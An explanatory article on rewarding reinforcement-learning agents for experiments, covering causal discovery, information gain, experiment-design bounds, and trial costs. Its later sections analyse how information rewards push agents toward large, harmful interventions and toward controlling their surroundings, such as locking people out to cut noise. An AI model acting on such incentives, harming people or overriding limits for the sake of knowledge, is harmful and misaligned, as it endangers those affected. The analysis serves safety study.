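# Safety and resource costs of rewarding real-world experimentation

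## What it means to reward an agent for experimenting

In reinforcement learning, an artificial agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and gradually shifts toward the actions that earn more of it. Designers usually tie the reward to a task, such as winning a game or moving a box. Some instead reward the agent for experimenting, either when a trial reduces its uncertainty about how its surroundings work or when the results show that it has found a real causal relation. Knowing causes, unlike knowing only correlations, lets an agent predict what its own actions will do. But real experiments use material, money and time, and some can injure people or wreck equipment.

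### Watching and intervening

In a room with a heater dial and a thermometer, the dial setting and the temperature might rise and fall together over many days. The dial may control the heater, which warms the room, or it may only be a gauge, wired to a sensor, that turns as the room warms for other reasons.

Suppose the hourly log shows "high and warm" 45% of the time, "low and cool" 45%, and each of the two mismatches 5%. A working dial would produce this log if the room were warm in 90% of the hours at the high setting and 10% of the hours at the low one. A gauge would produce the same log if it read high in 90% of warm hours and 10% of cool ones. Any joint distribution of two variables factorises both ways, as P(X)P(Y|X) and as P(Y)P(X|Y), and *Estimating Causal Direction and Confounding of Two Discrete Variables* (2016) bases its explanation of why observation falls short on this fact.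 *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026), a doctoral thesis on causal modelling, stresses that more data does not reduce the ambiguity. A longer log only gives more precise estimates of the same four percentages.

An intervention can show whether the dial controls the heater or is only a gauge. To intervene is to set a variable to a chosen value instead of observing the value it takes by itself. *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (Mooij, Peters and colleagues, 2014) defines a perfect intervention as one that forces a single variable to a value and leaves the rest of the system untouched. Under its definition, X causes Y if the distribution of Y depends on the value to which X is forced. Suppose someone turns the dial to high at randomly chosen hours. The room will be warm in 90% of those hours if the dial controls the heater, but in only 50%, the room's usual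 share, if the dial is a gauge. One reading leaves plenty of doubt about which it is, but a couple of dozen leave very little.

This gives a clear answer only if no hidden factor drives both variables. Suppose the heater is broken, and a timer turns the dial up at dawn, just as the sun begins to warm the room. Turning the dial by hand then doesn't change the temperature, which is also what would happen if the dial were a gauge. To tell the two cases apart, the experimenter has to warm the room some other way and see whether the dial moves. Mooij and colleagues give a real example in which countries with more breeding storks also record more births, and land area plausibly explains both.

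With extra assumptions, observational data can be used to identify which of two variables causes the other slightly better than chance. Some methods assume, for instance, that random noise adds to the effect independently of the cause, which leaves a faint asymmetry in the data. On a benchmark of 100 real cause-and-effect pairs, one of the best of these methods picked the right direction 63% of the time, plus or minus 10 percentage points, compared with 50% for guessing. Mooij and colleagues studied these methods because the decisive experiment is often too expensive, unethical or technically impossible.

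### Why good predictions are not enough

The same ambiguity explains why researchers ask for interventional tests before they credit an agent with finding real structure. *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places language-model agents in a simulated laboratory where hidden equations link the properties of crystals. An agent reads earlier measurements, may adjust the properties of one crystal, and must predict the resonance frequency of another. It must also submit a causal graph, whose arrows show which variables directly affect which others. On six-variable systems, with only the earlier measurements, OpenAI's GPT-5.2-high predicted the frequency correctly 92% of the time, but its graphs scored only 0.47 on the F1 scale, where 1 means that every arrow is present and none is spurious. When the agent could also make its own interventions, accuracy fell to 80% and the graph score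 rose to 0.80.

The fall in accuracy could be partly chance, since the main tests used at most 50 systems of each size and ran each system once. The gap between prediction and structure is harder to explain that way. If anything, the score of 0.47 overstates how much of the structure the agent recovered, because random guessing also earns a positive F1. *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (2026) for this reason includes a baseline that draws arrows at random, given only the number of variables. Agents that only intervened, without earlier records to narrow the possibilities, also did badly.

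*Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen et al., 2026) proves a related limit for agents that plan with a learned model of the world. When such an agent fails, the fault may lie in the model's forecasts or in the rule that turns forecasts into decisions. The paper constructs two-step environments that generate identical records over any number of episodes, though the model's share of the fault can be anything from none to all. No analysis of the records can distinguish the two extremes better than chance. The model may even be perfect for everything the agent has done so far. The ambiguity then concerns only actions the agent never tried, and trying them can resolve it.

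*Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) discusses the philosopher James Woodward's view that a relation counts as causal if it survives intervention. This is a stronger requirement than reproducing data, but Woodward adds that a relation may survive some interventions and fail under others. For example, turning up a dial may warm a room at settings one to five but blow a fuse at nine.

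### Measuring what an experiment teaches

To reward experiments, a designer needs a number for how much an experiment teaches. The usual one is information gain, the expected change in an agent's beliefs from an experiment. The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed it as a criterion for choosing experiments in 1956, as *Optimal experimental design* (2024) recounts. Write θ for the hypothesis in question, x for the experiment and y for its result. Then

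$$\mathrm{EIG}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y}\left[\sum_{\theta}p(\theta\mid y,x)\,\log_2\frac{p(\theta\mid y,x)}{p(\theta)}\right]$$

Here p(θ) is the probability the agent gives a hypothesis before the experiment, and p(θ | y, x) is the probability it gives afterwards. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The average is over the results the agent expects to see. The answer is in bits if the logarithms are base two and in nats if they are natural logarithms. One bit is about 0.69 nats.

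Suppose the agent gives "the dial drives the temperature" and "the temperature drives the dial" a probability of one half each. Another week of watching yields 0 bits, because both hypotheses predict the same log, so every ratio in the formula is 1 and its logarithm is 0. A perfect intervention, whose result can occur under only one hypothesis, moves the probabilities to 1 and 0 and yields log₂(1/0.5), or 1 bit. If the test points to the right hypothesis only 90% of the time, the probabilities move to 0.9 and 0.1, and the gain is 0.9 log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 log₂ 0.2, or about 0.53 bits. Repeating that test adds only about 0.21 bits on average, because resolving two equally likely hypotheses yields at most 1 bit in total. The first reading from the noisy heater in the log above yields less than either run of the 90% test, roughly 0.15 bits, because a warm room is common under both hypotheses.

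The reward depends on which hypotheses are on the list. Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, compute information gain over a fixed, finite list and note that the result may not be accurate for the full range of possibilities. In the heater example, the timer could be the true explanation even though the agent has never considered it. If a clean test of the dial then shows no change, all the probability moves onto the gauge, and the agent receives the full bit for becoming certain of a false explanation.

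### Three things a designer can pay for

An information reward is proportional to information gain. It is a kind of intrinsic reward, meaning one computed from the agent's own learning or behaviour rather than from success at an outside task. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022) surveys intrinsic rewards and describes the common practice of adding one to a task reward, with a weight on each. It also describes a reward for prediction error, which is easier to compute but attracts the agent to noise. An agent trained on this reward will stop to watch a screen of random static in a simulated building because it can never predict the next frame. An exact information reward would be zero there once the agent had learned that the static is random.

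Kriz and colleagues used an information reward to train language models on the game Twenty Questions, in which each question serves as an experiment on a hidden object. The reward averages over every possible answer, so a question's score does not depend on a lucky reply. The trained models gathered information better, even in categories they had not trained on, and some of the skill carried over to a test of clinical dialogue. A poor question in Twenty Questions only wastes a turn, so the result concerns how well models choose experiments and has little bearing on the physical damage experiments can do or the resources they use.

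It also matters whether an agent tries to reduce its uncertainty about the next measurement or about which mechanism is at work. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) reports that choosing experiments to distinguish between rival hypotheses recovered the true mechanisms more often, and with fewer queries, than earlier methods.

A designer can also reward an agent for correctly predicting the effect of an intervention. The agent commits to a forecast of what a change will do, somebody makes the change, and the reward depends on how well the forecast matches the result. So far, designers have used this method more often to test agents than to reward them. In *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), an agent gets a fixed number of rounds in a simulated world with an unknown force law. It then submits a proposed law, which the benchmark scores on particle paths the agent has not seen.

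An outcome reward is based on the measured result of an experiment, such as a higher yield or a stronger material. Some companies now train models on laboratory results in this way.

In the heater example, these incentives differ sharply. Once the agent knows that the dial works, it earns no information reward for turning it up. It still earns the full reward for correctly predicting that the room will warm, every time, unless someone else chooses the questions. If the designer rewards warmth, the agent also earns the full outcome reward, even if it has no idea why the room is warm. Before the agent knows whether the dial works, by contrast, a test in which nothing happens may earn a whole bit of information and no outcome reward.

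Published work often combines these rewards. Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, also trained models on Twenty Questions, using a weighted sum of information gain and an "outcome reward", which consists of a small penalty per question and a large bonus for naming the object. Because the bonus depends on a correct answer, it is closer to a reward for confirmed predictions than to a reward for a yield. They argue that asking informative questions and recognising when one knows enough to answer are separate skills. Their early runs support this, since the model rarely guessed and they had to begin training with the information term switched off. The finished method more than doubled the success rate of a model with seven billion parameters, but that result reflects the combined reward and cannot be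 attributed to the information reward alone.

### Causal Curiosity, an early example

*Causal Curiosity* (Sontakke, Mehrjou and colleagues, 2020) provided a well-defined reward for causal experiments. A simulated three-fingered robot handled blocks that differed in mass, size and shape. The algorithm applied the same sequence of movements to every block, recorded the resulting motions, and rewarded the sequence according to how compactly two clusters described the recordings. Pushing tends to score badly because mass, friction and shape all affect how far a block slides. Lifting scores well because only mass determines whether the block leaves the ground. After sorting the blocks into heavy and light, the algorithm repeated the process within each group to isolate the next property.

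Without being told to lift anything, the robot learned to grasp and lift blocks to sort them by weight, and to roll them to tell spheres from cubes. Planners trained on an outside reward needed about 2.5 times as much data to acquire such skills. Combining the two rewards gave worse results, which Sontakke and colleagues attribute to competing objectives. The robot earned its own reward for experiments whose results fell neatly into two groups. This is not strictly information gain, because the robot held no probabilities over hypotheses. All the experiments took place in simulation, where the algorithm reset the scene after each trial, so dropping a block did no damage.

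Other designs base the reward on the causal graph itself. *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions* (2020) rewards behaviour that the current graph predicts badly, and *CORE* (2024) rewards changes to the estimated graph. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World*, reward the agent for reaching states in which the graph's arrows remain uncertain, and then check those arrows by intervening. They give the example of a door that opens when pushed if it is unlocked but not if it is locked, so an agent that has met only one of the two conditions knows only half of the rule.

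### Costs, reversibility and safety

None of these formulas includes a penalty for experimenting unless the designer subtracts one. The most basic measure of the resources used is the number of trials. Theorists call the number needed to reach a conclusion with a stated reliability the sample complexity. Each trial takes time and money, even without physical equipment. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected over 2,600 records of experiments on AI systems, which together used more than 171,000 hours on H100 processors, an average of about 66 hours each. Physical experiments can also harm people, equipment and surroundings.

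Another worry is what the reward trains the agent to pursue. In the worked example, making a 90% reliable test fully reliable raises the reward from 0.53 bits to 1 bit, and the simplest way to do that may be to push harder on the system. Theorists study the extreme case, an idealised "knowledge-seeking agent" whose only goal is to maximise information about its environment.

How much a bad trial matters depends on whether the agent can recover from it. In an ergodic environment, the agent can reach every state from every other state, so it can recover from any mistake. An overheated room will cool down, and a simulator with a reset button can be restarted, but the agent cannot undo a burnt-out heater or a patient's death.

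Safe exploration means learning by trial while keeping the chance of harmful or irreversible events within a limit. For the heater, the limit might be one chance in a thousand of scorching the wall over the whole period of learning. The agent must stay within this limit from the first trial, when it knows least about which settings are dangerous.

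## How many experiments theory requires, and at what price

In the heater example, one intervention could tell a working dial from a gauge because only two causal graphs were possible. Three variables allow 25 graphs, even without feedback loops, and the number grows rapidly as variables are added. Theorists have worked out how many experiments it takes to find the right graph and how to choose the cheapest ones. In this literature, an experiment is a batch of trials in which the experimenter sets the same variables, and it may contain ten trials or ten thousand.

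### Graphs that fit the same observations

Suppose the room with the heater also has a humidity sensor. If the dial controls the temperature and the temperature controls the humidity, the dial and the humidity will vary together overall, but not among hours with the same temperature. The same pattern appears if the humidity controls the temperature and the temperature controls the dial, or if the temperature controls both, so passive records cannot distinguish these three causal graphs.

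If the dial and the sun both warm the room, they may be unrelated over the whole year, but they become related when we look only at warm hours, because a room that is warm with the dial on low was probably in the sun. Only the graph with both arrows pointing at the temperature produces this pattern, so in this case observation alone is enough to determine the direction of both arrows.

Graphs that imply the same independences form a Markov equivalence class. *N−1 Experiments Suffice to Determine the Causal Relations Among N Variables* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2004) sorts the 25 graphs on three variables into 11 such classes. Four classes contain a single graph, and the largest contains the six graphs in which every variable is directly linked to every other. For a fully linked system of any size, perfect passive data reveal all the links but none of their directions.

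Setting a variable at random disconnects it from its usual causes, so anything that still varies with it must be one of its effects. This also removes some information. If turning a dial doesn't change the temperature, the dial may be a gauge that only displays the temperature, or the two may be unrelated. Much of the theory concerns how to tell such cases apart with as few further experiments as possible.

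### Seven experiments or four

Eberhardt and colleagues prove that N−1 experiments, each setting one variable, are enough to determine the causal structure of any system of N variables when N is greater than two. Each experiment reveals the direction of every link to the variable it sets, while the links among the other variables stay visible. After N−1 experiments, the experimenter has set every variable but one, and the directions of that variable's links are already known from the experiments on the variables it links to.

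Fewer experiments may not be enough. If an experimenter has set all but two variables, and those two cause everything else, the results so far don't show which of the two drives the other. Choosing each experiment based on earlier results does not improve this worst case, although a lucky choice can reduce the number of experiments needed. If X drives both Y and Z, an experimenter who starts with X needs only one experiment.

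The bound is much lower than the number of experiments that may be needed with the textbook method of varying one factor while holding all the others constant. For ten genes with three levels of expression each, that method could take 295,245 experiments, compared with nine under this bound.

An experimenter who can set many variables at once needs fewer still. *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) shows that log₂(N) + 1 experiments, with the logarithm rounded down, are enough for N variables, and that the worst case requires that many. For every pair of variables, the experimenter has to set one while leaving the other free, which gives the direction of any causal link between them. Each pair also needs a second test, either with the roles reversed or with both variables free, to find out whether a link exists. An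 experiment that sets both variables reveals nothing about the link between them.

For eight variables, A to H, the following plan meets these conditions:

| Experiment | Variables set at random |
|---|---|
| 1 | E, F, G, H |
| 2 | C, D, G, H |
| 3 | B, D, F, H |
| 4 | none |

The first three experiments separate every pair of variables. But all three set H, so a fourth, passive run is needed to distinguish an arrow into H from no link. Eight variables therefore take four experiments instead of seven, and a thousand take ten instead of 999.

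The shorter plan manipulates the system more heavily. Each of its three experiments sets four of the eight variables at once, for 12 settings in all, whereas the plan with seven experiments makes seven. If equipment or caution limits each experiment to setting two variables, the formula of Eberhardt and colleagues gives five experiments for eight variables.

Both bounds assume that the experimenter has measured every common cause, that the system has no feedback loops, and that the data in each experiment reveal every independence without error. Eberhardt and colleagues call their bounds "combinatorial rather than statistical". For systems with feedback loops, the lower bound in *Near-Optimal Experiment Design in Linear non-Gaussian Cyclic Models* (2025) is the smallest number of variables whose removal would break every loop.

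### Starting from a known equivalence class

The figures of seven and four apply to an experimenter who knows nothing in advance. Plentiful passive data can show which variables are linked and the direction of some of those links, so experiments only need to determine the remaining directions. No experiment has to separate two variables that aren't linked.

Choosing which variables to set in each experiment is a graph-colouring problem. Each variable gets a colour that none of its linked variables share, and each colour has its own string of binary digits. The first experiment sets every variable whose first digit is 1, the second does the same with the second digit, and so on. Linked variables differ in at least one digit, so some experiment sets one and leaves the other free. *Cost-Optimal Learning of Causal Graphs* (Kocaoglu, Dimakis and Vishwanath, 2017) proves that a plan fixed in advance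 can orient every possible graph with the given links only if it separates every linked pair in this way. A graph that needs χ colours therefore needs log₂ χ experiments, rounded up.

The links that observation leaves without a direction always form a type of graph in which χ equals the size of the largest clique, the largest group of variables that are all linked to one another. If all eight variables form one clique, χ is 8 and the experimenter needs three experiments in addition to the passive data, which matches the earlier total of four. If they form a chain, χ is 2, and one experiment that sets alternate variables orients all seven links. With one variable per experiment, the chain takes four experiments, compared with seven for the clique, because the experimenter must set at least one end of every link.

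### Putting a price on each variable

Kocaoglu and colleagues give each variable its own cost, whereas counting experiments treats turning a dial and giving a drug as equally expensive. An experiment's cost is the sum of the costs of the variables it sets, and a plan's cost is the sum of the costs of its experiments. The model assumes that there are no hidden variables and that the experimenter already knows which variables are linked and fixes the whole plan before seeing any results.

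If the plan may contain any number of experiments, a computer can find the cheapest plan in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of variables. It finds the group of variables with the highest total cost that has no links within it, and leaves those variables out of every experiment. It then colours the remaining variables so that no two linked variables share a colour. The plan has one experiment for each colour, which sets all the variables of that colour.

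For eight fully linked variables, the experimenter leaves only the most expensive variable untouched and sets each of the other seven once, in separate experiments. With additive prices of $100 a setting, this costs $700, while the four-experiment plan requires 12 settings and costs $1,200. The four-experiment plan is cheaper only if each experiment also has a fixed cost, which would have to exceed about $167 with these numbers.

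Limiting the number of experiments makes the problem much harder. *Experimental Design for Cost-Aware Learning of Causal Graphs* (Lindgren, Kocaoglu and colleagues, 2018) keeps the other assumptions and proves that finding the lowest-cost plan within such a limit is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time. This is true even when every variable costs the same to intervene on. A plan with the fewest experiments can still be found in polynomial time for the graphs that remain after learning from observational data.

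Lindgren and colleagues also give a fast method whose plans cost at most 2+ε times the optimum, where ε shrinks as the system and the permitted number of experiments grow. The guarantee holds only if at least log₂ χ + log₂ log₂ N + 5 experiments are permitted. For eight fully linked variables, that means ten experiments, while setting one variable at a time would take only seven, so the guarantee is useful only for larger systems. In practice the method did better than the guarantee. On random graphs with a limit of five experiments, its plans cost close to the optimum, and for 10,000 variables it took 5 seconds, compared with 128 for an exact solver.

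In their simulations with 10,000 variables and at most ten settings per experiment, one plan used 510 experiments. Another used 561, or 10% more, but cost 22% less because it avoided more of the expensive variables.

Elrefaev and Pan (2024), in *Causal Discovery by Interventions via Integer Programming*, object that additive prices may not fit many real cases, and they allow a separate price for every possible experiment. Two drugs could then cost more together than separately, for instance because they interact. The drawback is that the list of prices grows quickly with the number of variables. Even if no experiment sets more than half of the variables, eight variables allow 163 different experiments and 30 variables allow over 600 million.

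### Hidden causes and forbidden interventions

These savings depend on having measured every common cause. If there may be an unmeasured one, like the dawn timer, the passive run can no longer serve as the second test for a pair. *Efficient Intervention Design for Causal Discovery with Latents* (Addanki, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2020) proves that for every pair of variables, one experiment must set the first and leave the second free, and another must do the reverse.

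The experimenter therefore has to set every variable at least once. Eight variables now require eight experiments instead of seven if each experiment sets only one variable, and five instead of four if experiments may set several. One such five-experiment plan sets each variable in a different pair of experiments, which makes 16 settings in all.

Even these experiments reveal only which variables influence which others, not whether an influence is direct. For that goal, Addanki and colleagues can find a plan that costs at most twice the optimum. They knew of no description of the lowest-cost plan for recovering the whole graph, including hidden causes. Eberhardt and colleagues conjectured that N single-variable experiments, or 2 log₂ N multi-variable ones, always suffice to find the causal relations among N measured variables. For eight variables, that would be eight single-variable experiments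 or six multi-variable ones.

One way to reduce the cost of experiments is to accept an incomplete graph. Addanki, McGregor and Musco (2020), in *Intervention Efficient Algorithms for Approximate Learning of Causal Graphs*, also allow hidden causes, and start from a list of links or possible links. Their plans cost about two to four times the optimum and orient all but εN² of the links, where N is the number of variables and the user chooses ε. With 1,000 variables and ε at 0.01, a plan may leave 10,000 links unoriented, which is every link in a system where each variable directly affects ten others.

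Some interventions are impossible or impermissible at any price. Kocaoglu and colleagues give the example of a study of smoking and cancer. Forcing people to smoke would be very hard, so smoking gets a high price. No experimenter can assign cancer to a participant, so cancer is forbidden, with an infinite price. The cheapest plan will then avoid setting cancer if any plan has a finite price. Lindgren and colleagues show that a finite plan exists exactly when no two forbidden variables share a link of unknown direction, because orienting that link requires setting one of them. If there may be hidden causes, a single forbidden variable rules out a finite plan, since the experimenter has to set every variable.

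An experimenter with a narrower question may still get an answer. Akbari, Etesami and Kiyavash (2022), in *Experimental Design for Causal Effect Identification*, assume that the graph is known and look for the cheapest set of interventions that determines one particular effect. They too give forbidden variables an infinite price, but other interventions can sometimes replace the forbidden ones. Finding the cheapest set is NP-complete, even when every intervention has the same price.

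An infinite price works as a safety device only if somebody knows about the danger beforehand. The price also applies to the variable as a whole, so for the dial that blows a fuse only at nine, the only options are to forbid every setting or to charge the same for all of them. A high but finite price forbids nothing, so if every workable plan includes the dangerous variable, the cheapest plan will include it too.

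### From experiments to trials

So far each experiment has delivered a perfect answer. A real experimenter compares noisy averages, and the number of trials depends on how large the effect is compared with the noise. Let σ be the standard deviation of the measurement among trials under the same conditions, and δ the difference in averages that the experimenter wants to detect. The standard formula for the number of trials in each arm of a two-arm comparison is

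$$n\approx\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}\approx\frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, meaning a 5% chance of reporting an effect where none exists. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size δ if there is one.

Eight variables with one variable per experiment need seven arms, plus an eighth in which nobody sets anything and which serves as the control for all the others. At an illustrative price of $10 a trial, the bill is as follows:

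| Effect size δ | Trials per arm | Total trials | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1σ | 1,600 | 12,800 | $128,000 |
| 0.2σ | 400 | 3,200 | $32,000 |
| 0.5σ | 64 | 512 | $5,120 |
| σ | 16 | 128 | $1,280 |

The cost depends far more on effect size than on the number of experiments. Allowing for hidden causes adds one arm, which raises the cost in the top row by $16,000. Making every effect ten times larger cuts the cost by 99%, which gives an agent that pays for its own trials a reason to intervene more strongly on the system.

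The shorter plan does not reduce these totals proportionally. When an experiment sets four variables at random, each trial provides information about all four, but the random settings also add variation in every variable they affect. Eberhardt and colleagues consider it hard to say in general whether many small experiments are better than a few large ones.

### How far to trust the bill

The formula treats σ as known. If the true noise is 1.5 times the planned value, the experimenter needs 2.25 times as many trials, or 28,800 in the top row. An experimenter who doesn't notice and stops at 12,800 has slightly less than a 50% chance of detecting each effect, instead of the planned 80%.

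The 5% error rate applies to one comparison, but seven experiments that each check the other seven variables involve 49 comparisons. Even if no variable affected another, the experimenter could expect two or three false arrows. A simple remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% among the 49 tests. This raises the multiplier in the formula from 16 to about 34 and the top row to roughly 27,200 trials. The experimenter may also miss real effects. If there are seven, and each has an independent 80% chance of detection, the chance of finding them all is only 21%. Raising that to 80%, with the correction in place, takes about 42,400 trials and $424,000, more than three times the original figure.

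Even that larger total is not enough to recover the full causal graph. A difference in averages shows that one variable affects another, but telling a direct influence from an indirect one requires comparing trials in which the variables in between have similar values. Eberhardt and colleagues point out that this splits the data into ever smaller groups, so their assumption of perfect data is least realistic for densely linked systems.

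Imperfect interventions can require even more trials and can lead to wrong conclusions. If an attempt to switch off a gene works in only half of the cells, the average effect halves and the number of trials needed to detect it quadruples. If the attempt also disturbs a second gene, the experimenter may draw a causal arrow from the wrong gene, and more trials will only make the mistake look more certain. Recent work on experimental design still tends to ignore these problems. For example, *From Observation to Orientation* (2025) presents a method that chooses each experiment based on earlier ones, but it assumes perfect interventions and an independence test that never errs.

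Several results from 2026 give specific numbers of trials. *Causal Discovery in Action* (2026) studies chain reactions in which blocking one component always stops everything downstream of it. The only possible error is to classify an unrelated component as downstream because it happened to stay inactive in every trial. If an unrelated component activates with probability at least q, and the experimenter blocks each of N components in at least n trials, the chance of any error is at most N(N−1)e^(−qn). For eight components, q of 0.1 and a 5% chance of any error, the bound gives 71 trials per component, or 568 in all. The bound covers every pair, so it needs no correction for multiple tests. The number of trials is this low because blocking has an all-or-nothing effect, which few systems outside this class will share.

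*FOCUS* (Xu and Zhang, 2026) covers a more general case, in which each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus bell-shaped noise. Its algorithm starts with no data, chooses interventions one at a time, and stops once it has enough evidence for both the graph and the strength of every arrow. The 16σ²/δ² formula does not justify stopping early. An experimenter who checks after every trial and stops at the first significant result will report too many false effects. Xu and Zhang cite evidence that clinical trials halted early for apparent benefit exaggerate the benefit.

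They prove that every reliable algorithm needs a number of trials that grows at least in proportion to log(1/α), where α is the permitted chance of error, and that their own algorithm matches this rate up to a constant that depends on the system. Greater certainty therefore requires relatively few extra trials. Reducing α from 5% to 0.5% multiplies the leading term of the trial count by about 1.8, whereas detecting an effect one tenth the size multiplies the trials by 100.

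In simulations with five to seven variables, Xu and Zhang's method started slightly slower than random interventions but then recovered graphs more accurately for the same number of trials. It often found the right graph well before it had good estimates of the arrows' strengths. The guarantee still assumes perfect interventions, no hidden causes, and a known limit on the strength of the weakest arrow. It also assumes known limits on the noise, which is weaker than assuming the noise itself is known.

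*The relative value of interventional and observational samples* (Lungu, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how much cheap passive data can reduce the need for experiments in the case of two variables with the same kind of noise. With passive data alone, the probability that a Bayesian learner gives to the true causal direction settles at a value that depends on the learner's prior beliefs. Once interventions make up a fixed share of the data, the error falls exponentially.

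In one simulation, where the experimenter sets the cause, the error declined at a rate of 0.53 per sample when a tenth of the data was passive, 0.30 when half was and 0.07 when nine tenths was. At those rates, cutting the error a hundredfold takes about 9, 15 or 66 samples, and roughly seven or eight of them are interventions in every case. Some fifty additional passive observations therefore replace about one intervention. Passive data matter more when the experimenter sets the effect instead, because interventions alone then cannot show whether the other variable causes it or the two have no causal link.

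Exponential decline also requires a link between the two variables. Lungu and colleagues show that without one, the remaining doubt shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples, so reducing it tenfold takes about a hundred times as much data.

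## Why rewarding information favours large interventions and control

Stronger interventions save money because they need fewer trials. An information reward gives an agent a reason to intervene strongly even when trials are free. It also gives the agent a reason to keep everything else in its surroundings constant, because disturbances add noise to the results.

### Two incentives from one formula

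Suppose an agent turns a heater dial up by x notches and measures the change in temperature, Y. It assumes that

$$Y=\beta x+\text{noise}$$

where β is the number of degrees per notch. The agent's beliefs about β start as a bell curve centred on zero, with variance τ². The noise comes from draughts, sunshine and people opening the door, and it has variance σ². Statisticians measure the precision of a belief as one divided by its variance. The agent starts with a precision of 1/τ², and each trial adds x²/σ², so n trials multiply the precision by 1 + nx²τ²/σ². The information gain is half the logarithm of that factor:

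$$\text{information}=\tfrac12\log_2\left(1+\frac{n\,x^2\,\tau^2}{\sigma^2}\right)\ \text{bits}$$

With τ equal to 1, the formula gives these values:

| Trials n | Size of intervention x | Noise σ | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 bits |
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 3.33 bits |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 3.33 bits |
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 3.33 bits |

One large turn of the dial brings the agent as much reward as 100 small ones. Cutting the noise tenfold brings the same gain, and the agent might do this by sealing the windows and locking people out.

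*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) defines terms for the two effects. An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if it can raise its expected score by influencing that variable. An impact incentive also covers influence that is only a side effect. Under an information reward, the agent has an instrumental control incentive over the noise, while a scorched wall behind the heater would be a side effect. Carey shows that a causal diagram is often enough to rule out an incentive. For example, if no path of arrows leads from the agent's actions to the draughts and the door, the agent cannot gain by trying to control them.

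The reward for repeating an experiment falls quickly. The first trial at x = 10 earns 3.33 bits, but a second at the same setting earns only 0.5. To earn 3.33 bits again, the agent would have to turn the dial by about 100 notches on the second trial and about 1,000 on the third.

### Putting a price on harm

The obvious remedy is to charge the agent for the damage. Suppose harm grows with x², and the designer subtracts a price of c·x² from the information, measured here in nats. For one trial with τ and σ equal to 1, the agent's score is

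$$\tfrac12\ln(1+x^2)-c\,x^2$$

Raising x² slightly adds information at a rate of 1/(2(1 + x²)) and harm at a rate of c. The best intervention makes these rates equal, so x² = 1/(2c) − 1. When c is 0.125, x² is 3, so the agent turns the dial by about 1.7 notches and learns exactly 1 bit. When c is 0.5 or more, the agent leaves the dial alone.

Now suppose that the true harm is 0.125 but the designer sets the penalty at a tenth of that, 0.0125. The best x² becomes 39, so x is about 6.2 notches. The agent learns 2.7 bits instead of 1, but does 13 times as much harm. At the true penalty, that harm would count for 4.9 nats and the information for only 1.8, yet the agent prefers this experiment.

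A designer who judges the harm correctly can still make the same mistake by putting too much weight on the information reward. Multiplying that weight by ten affects the agent's choice in the same way as dividing the penalty for harm by ten.

The formula also shows when a penalty for harm will make an agent split a large intervention into small ones. Three trials at x = 1 provide as much information as one trial at x² = 3, and they do the same total harm if harm is proportional to x². In that case, the agent will prefer the single large trial if each trial also takes time. For the same information, splitting reduces total harm if harm grows faster than x² and increases it if harm grows more slowly.

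### What one variable leaves out

The agent in this example already knows that the effect is linear at every setting. A real heater has a maximum output, and turning the dial to nine may blow a fuse. The agent might then learn little about the effect of one notch from a trial at ten. Noise may also grow with the size of the intervention, which would remove much of the advantage of a large one.

The largest intervention may no longer be the most informative if the agent is looking for a threshold. Suppose it knows that a fuse blows at or above some dial setting from one to eight, and it considers all eight equally likely. The agent would learn nothing by turning the dial to eight, because the fuse is certain to blow. Turning it to four yields 1 bit, the most that any yes-or-no test can yield, but has a 50% chance of blowing the fuse. If a safety rule limits that chance to one in a thousand,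 a single test can yield at most about 0.011 bits.

The linear model thus proves that large interventions and control of the surroundings can be the best strategy even when an information reward works exactly as designed. It can't show how often real experiments resemble it. It also treats harm as a known function of one variable, but a real intervention may affect many things that nobody thought to measure.

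### Agents whose only goal is knowledge

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) proposed an agent whose only reward is information and whose goal is to explore its entire world optimally. It is a variant of AIXI, an idealised reward-maximising agent that considers every computable world consistent with its observations and gives simpler worlds more weight. AIXI may stop exploring too early and settle for a poor strategy. For a knowledge-seeking agent, the usual trade-off between exploring and exploiting reduces to exploring alone, according to *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017).

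Orseau's first agent sought entropy, meaning observations it considered improbable. In a deterministic world, this is the same as seeking information, because the agent can be surprised only if it is unsure which world it is in. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that this equivalence fails once the world contains noise. Aslanides and colleagues explain the difference by splitting the probability of an observation into the weight the agent gives each hypothesis and the chance of the observation under that hypothesis. An entropy reward counts uncertainty from both sources, while an information reward counts only changes in the weights.

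In the heater example, an agent rewarded for entropy would open the windows to increase the noise, while an agent rewarded for information would seal them to reduce it. If x and τ are 1, raising the noise from σ = 1 to σ = 10 increases the entropy of the temperature reading by 2.8 bits but reduces the reading's information about β from 0.5 bits to 0.007.

In an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau acknowledged the flaw, saying that the 2011 agent might stare at a detuned television forever. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, replaced entropy with information gain and showed that the new agent doesn't treat noise as information. They also showed that it avoids actions leading to inescapable traps, because it would have nothing more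 to learn there.

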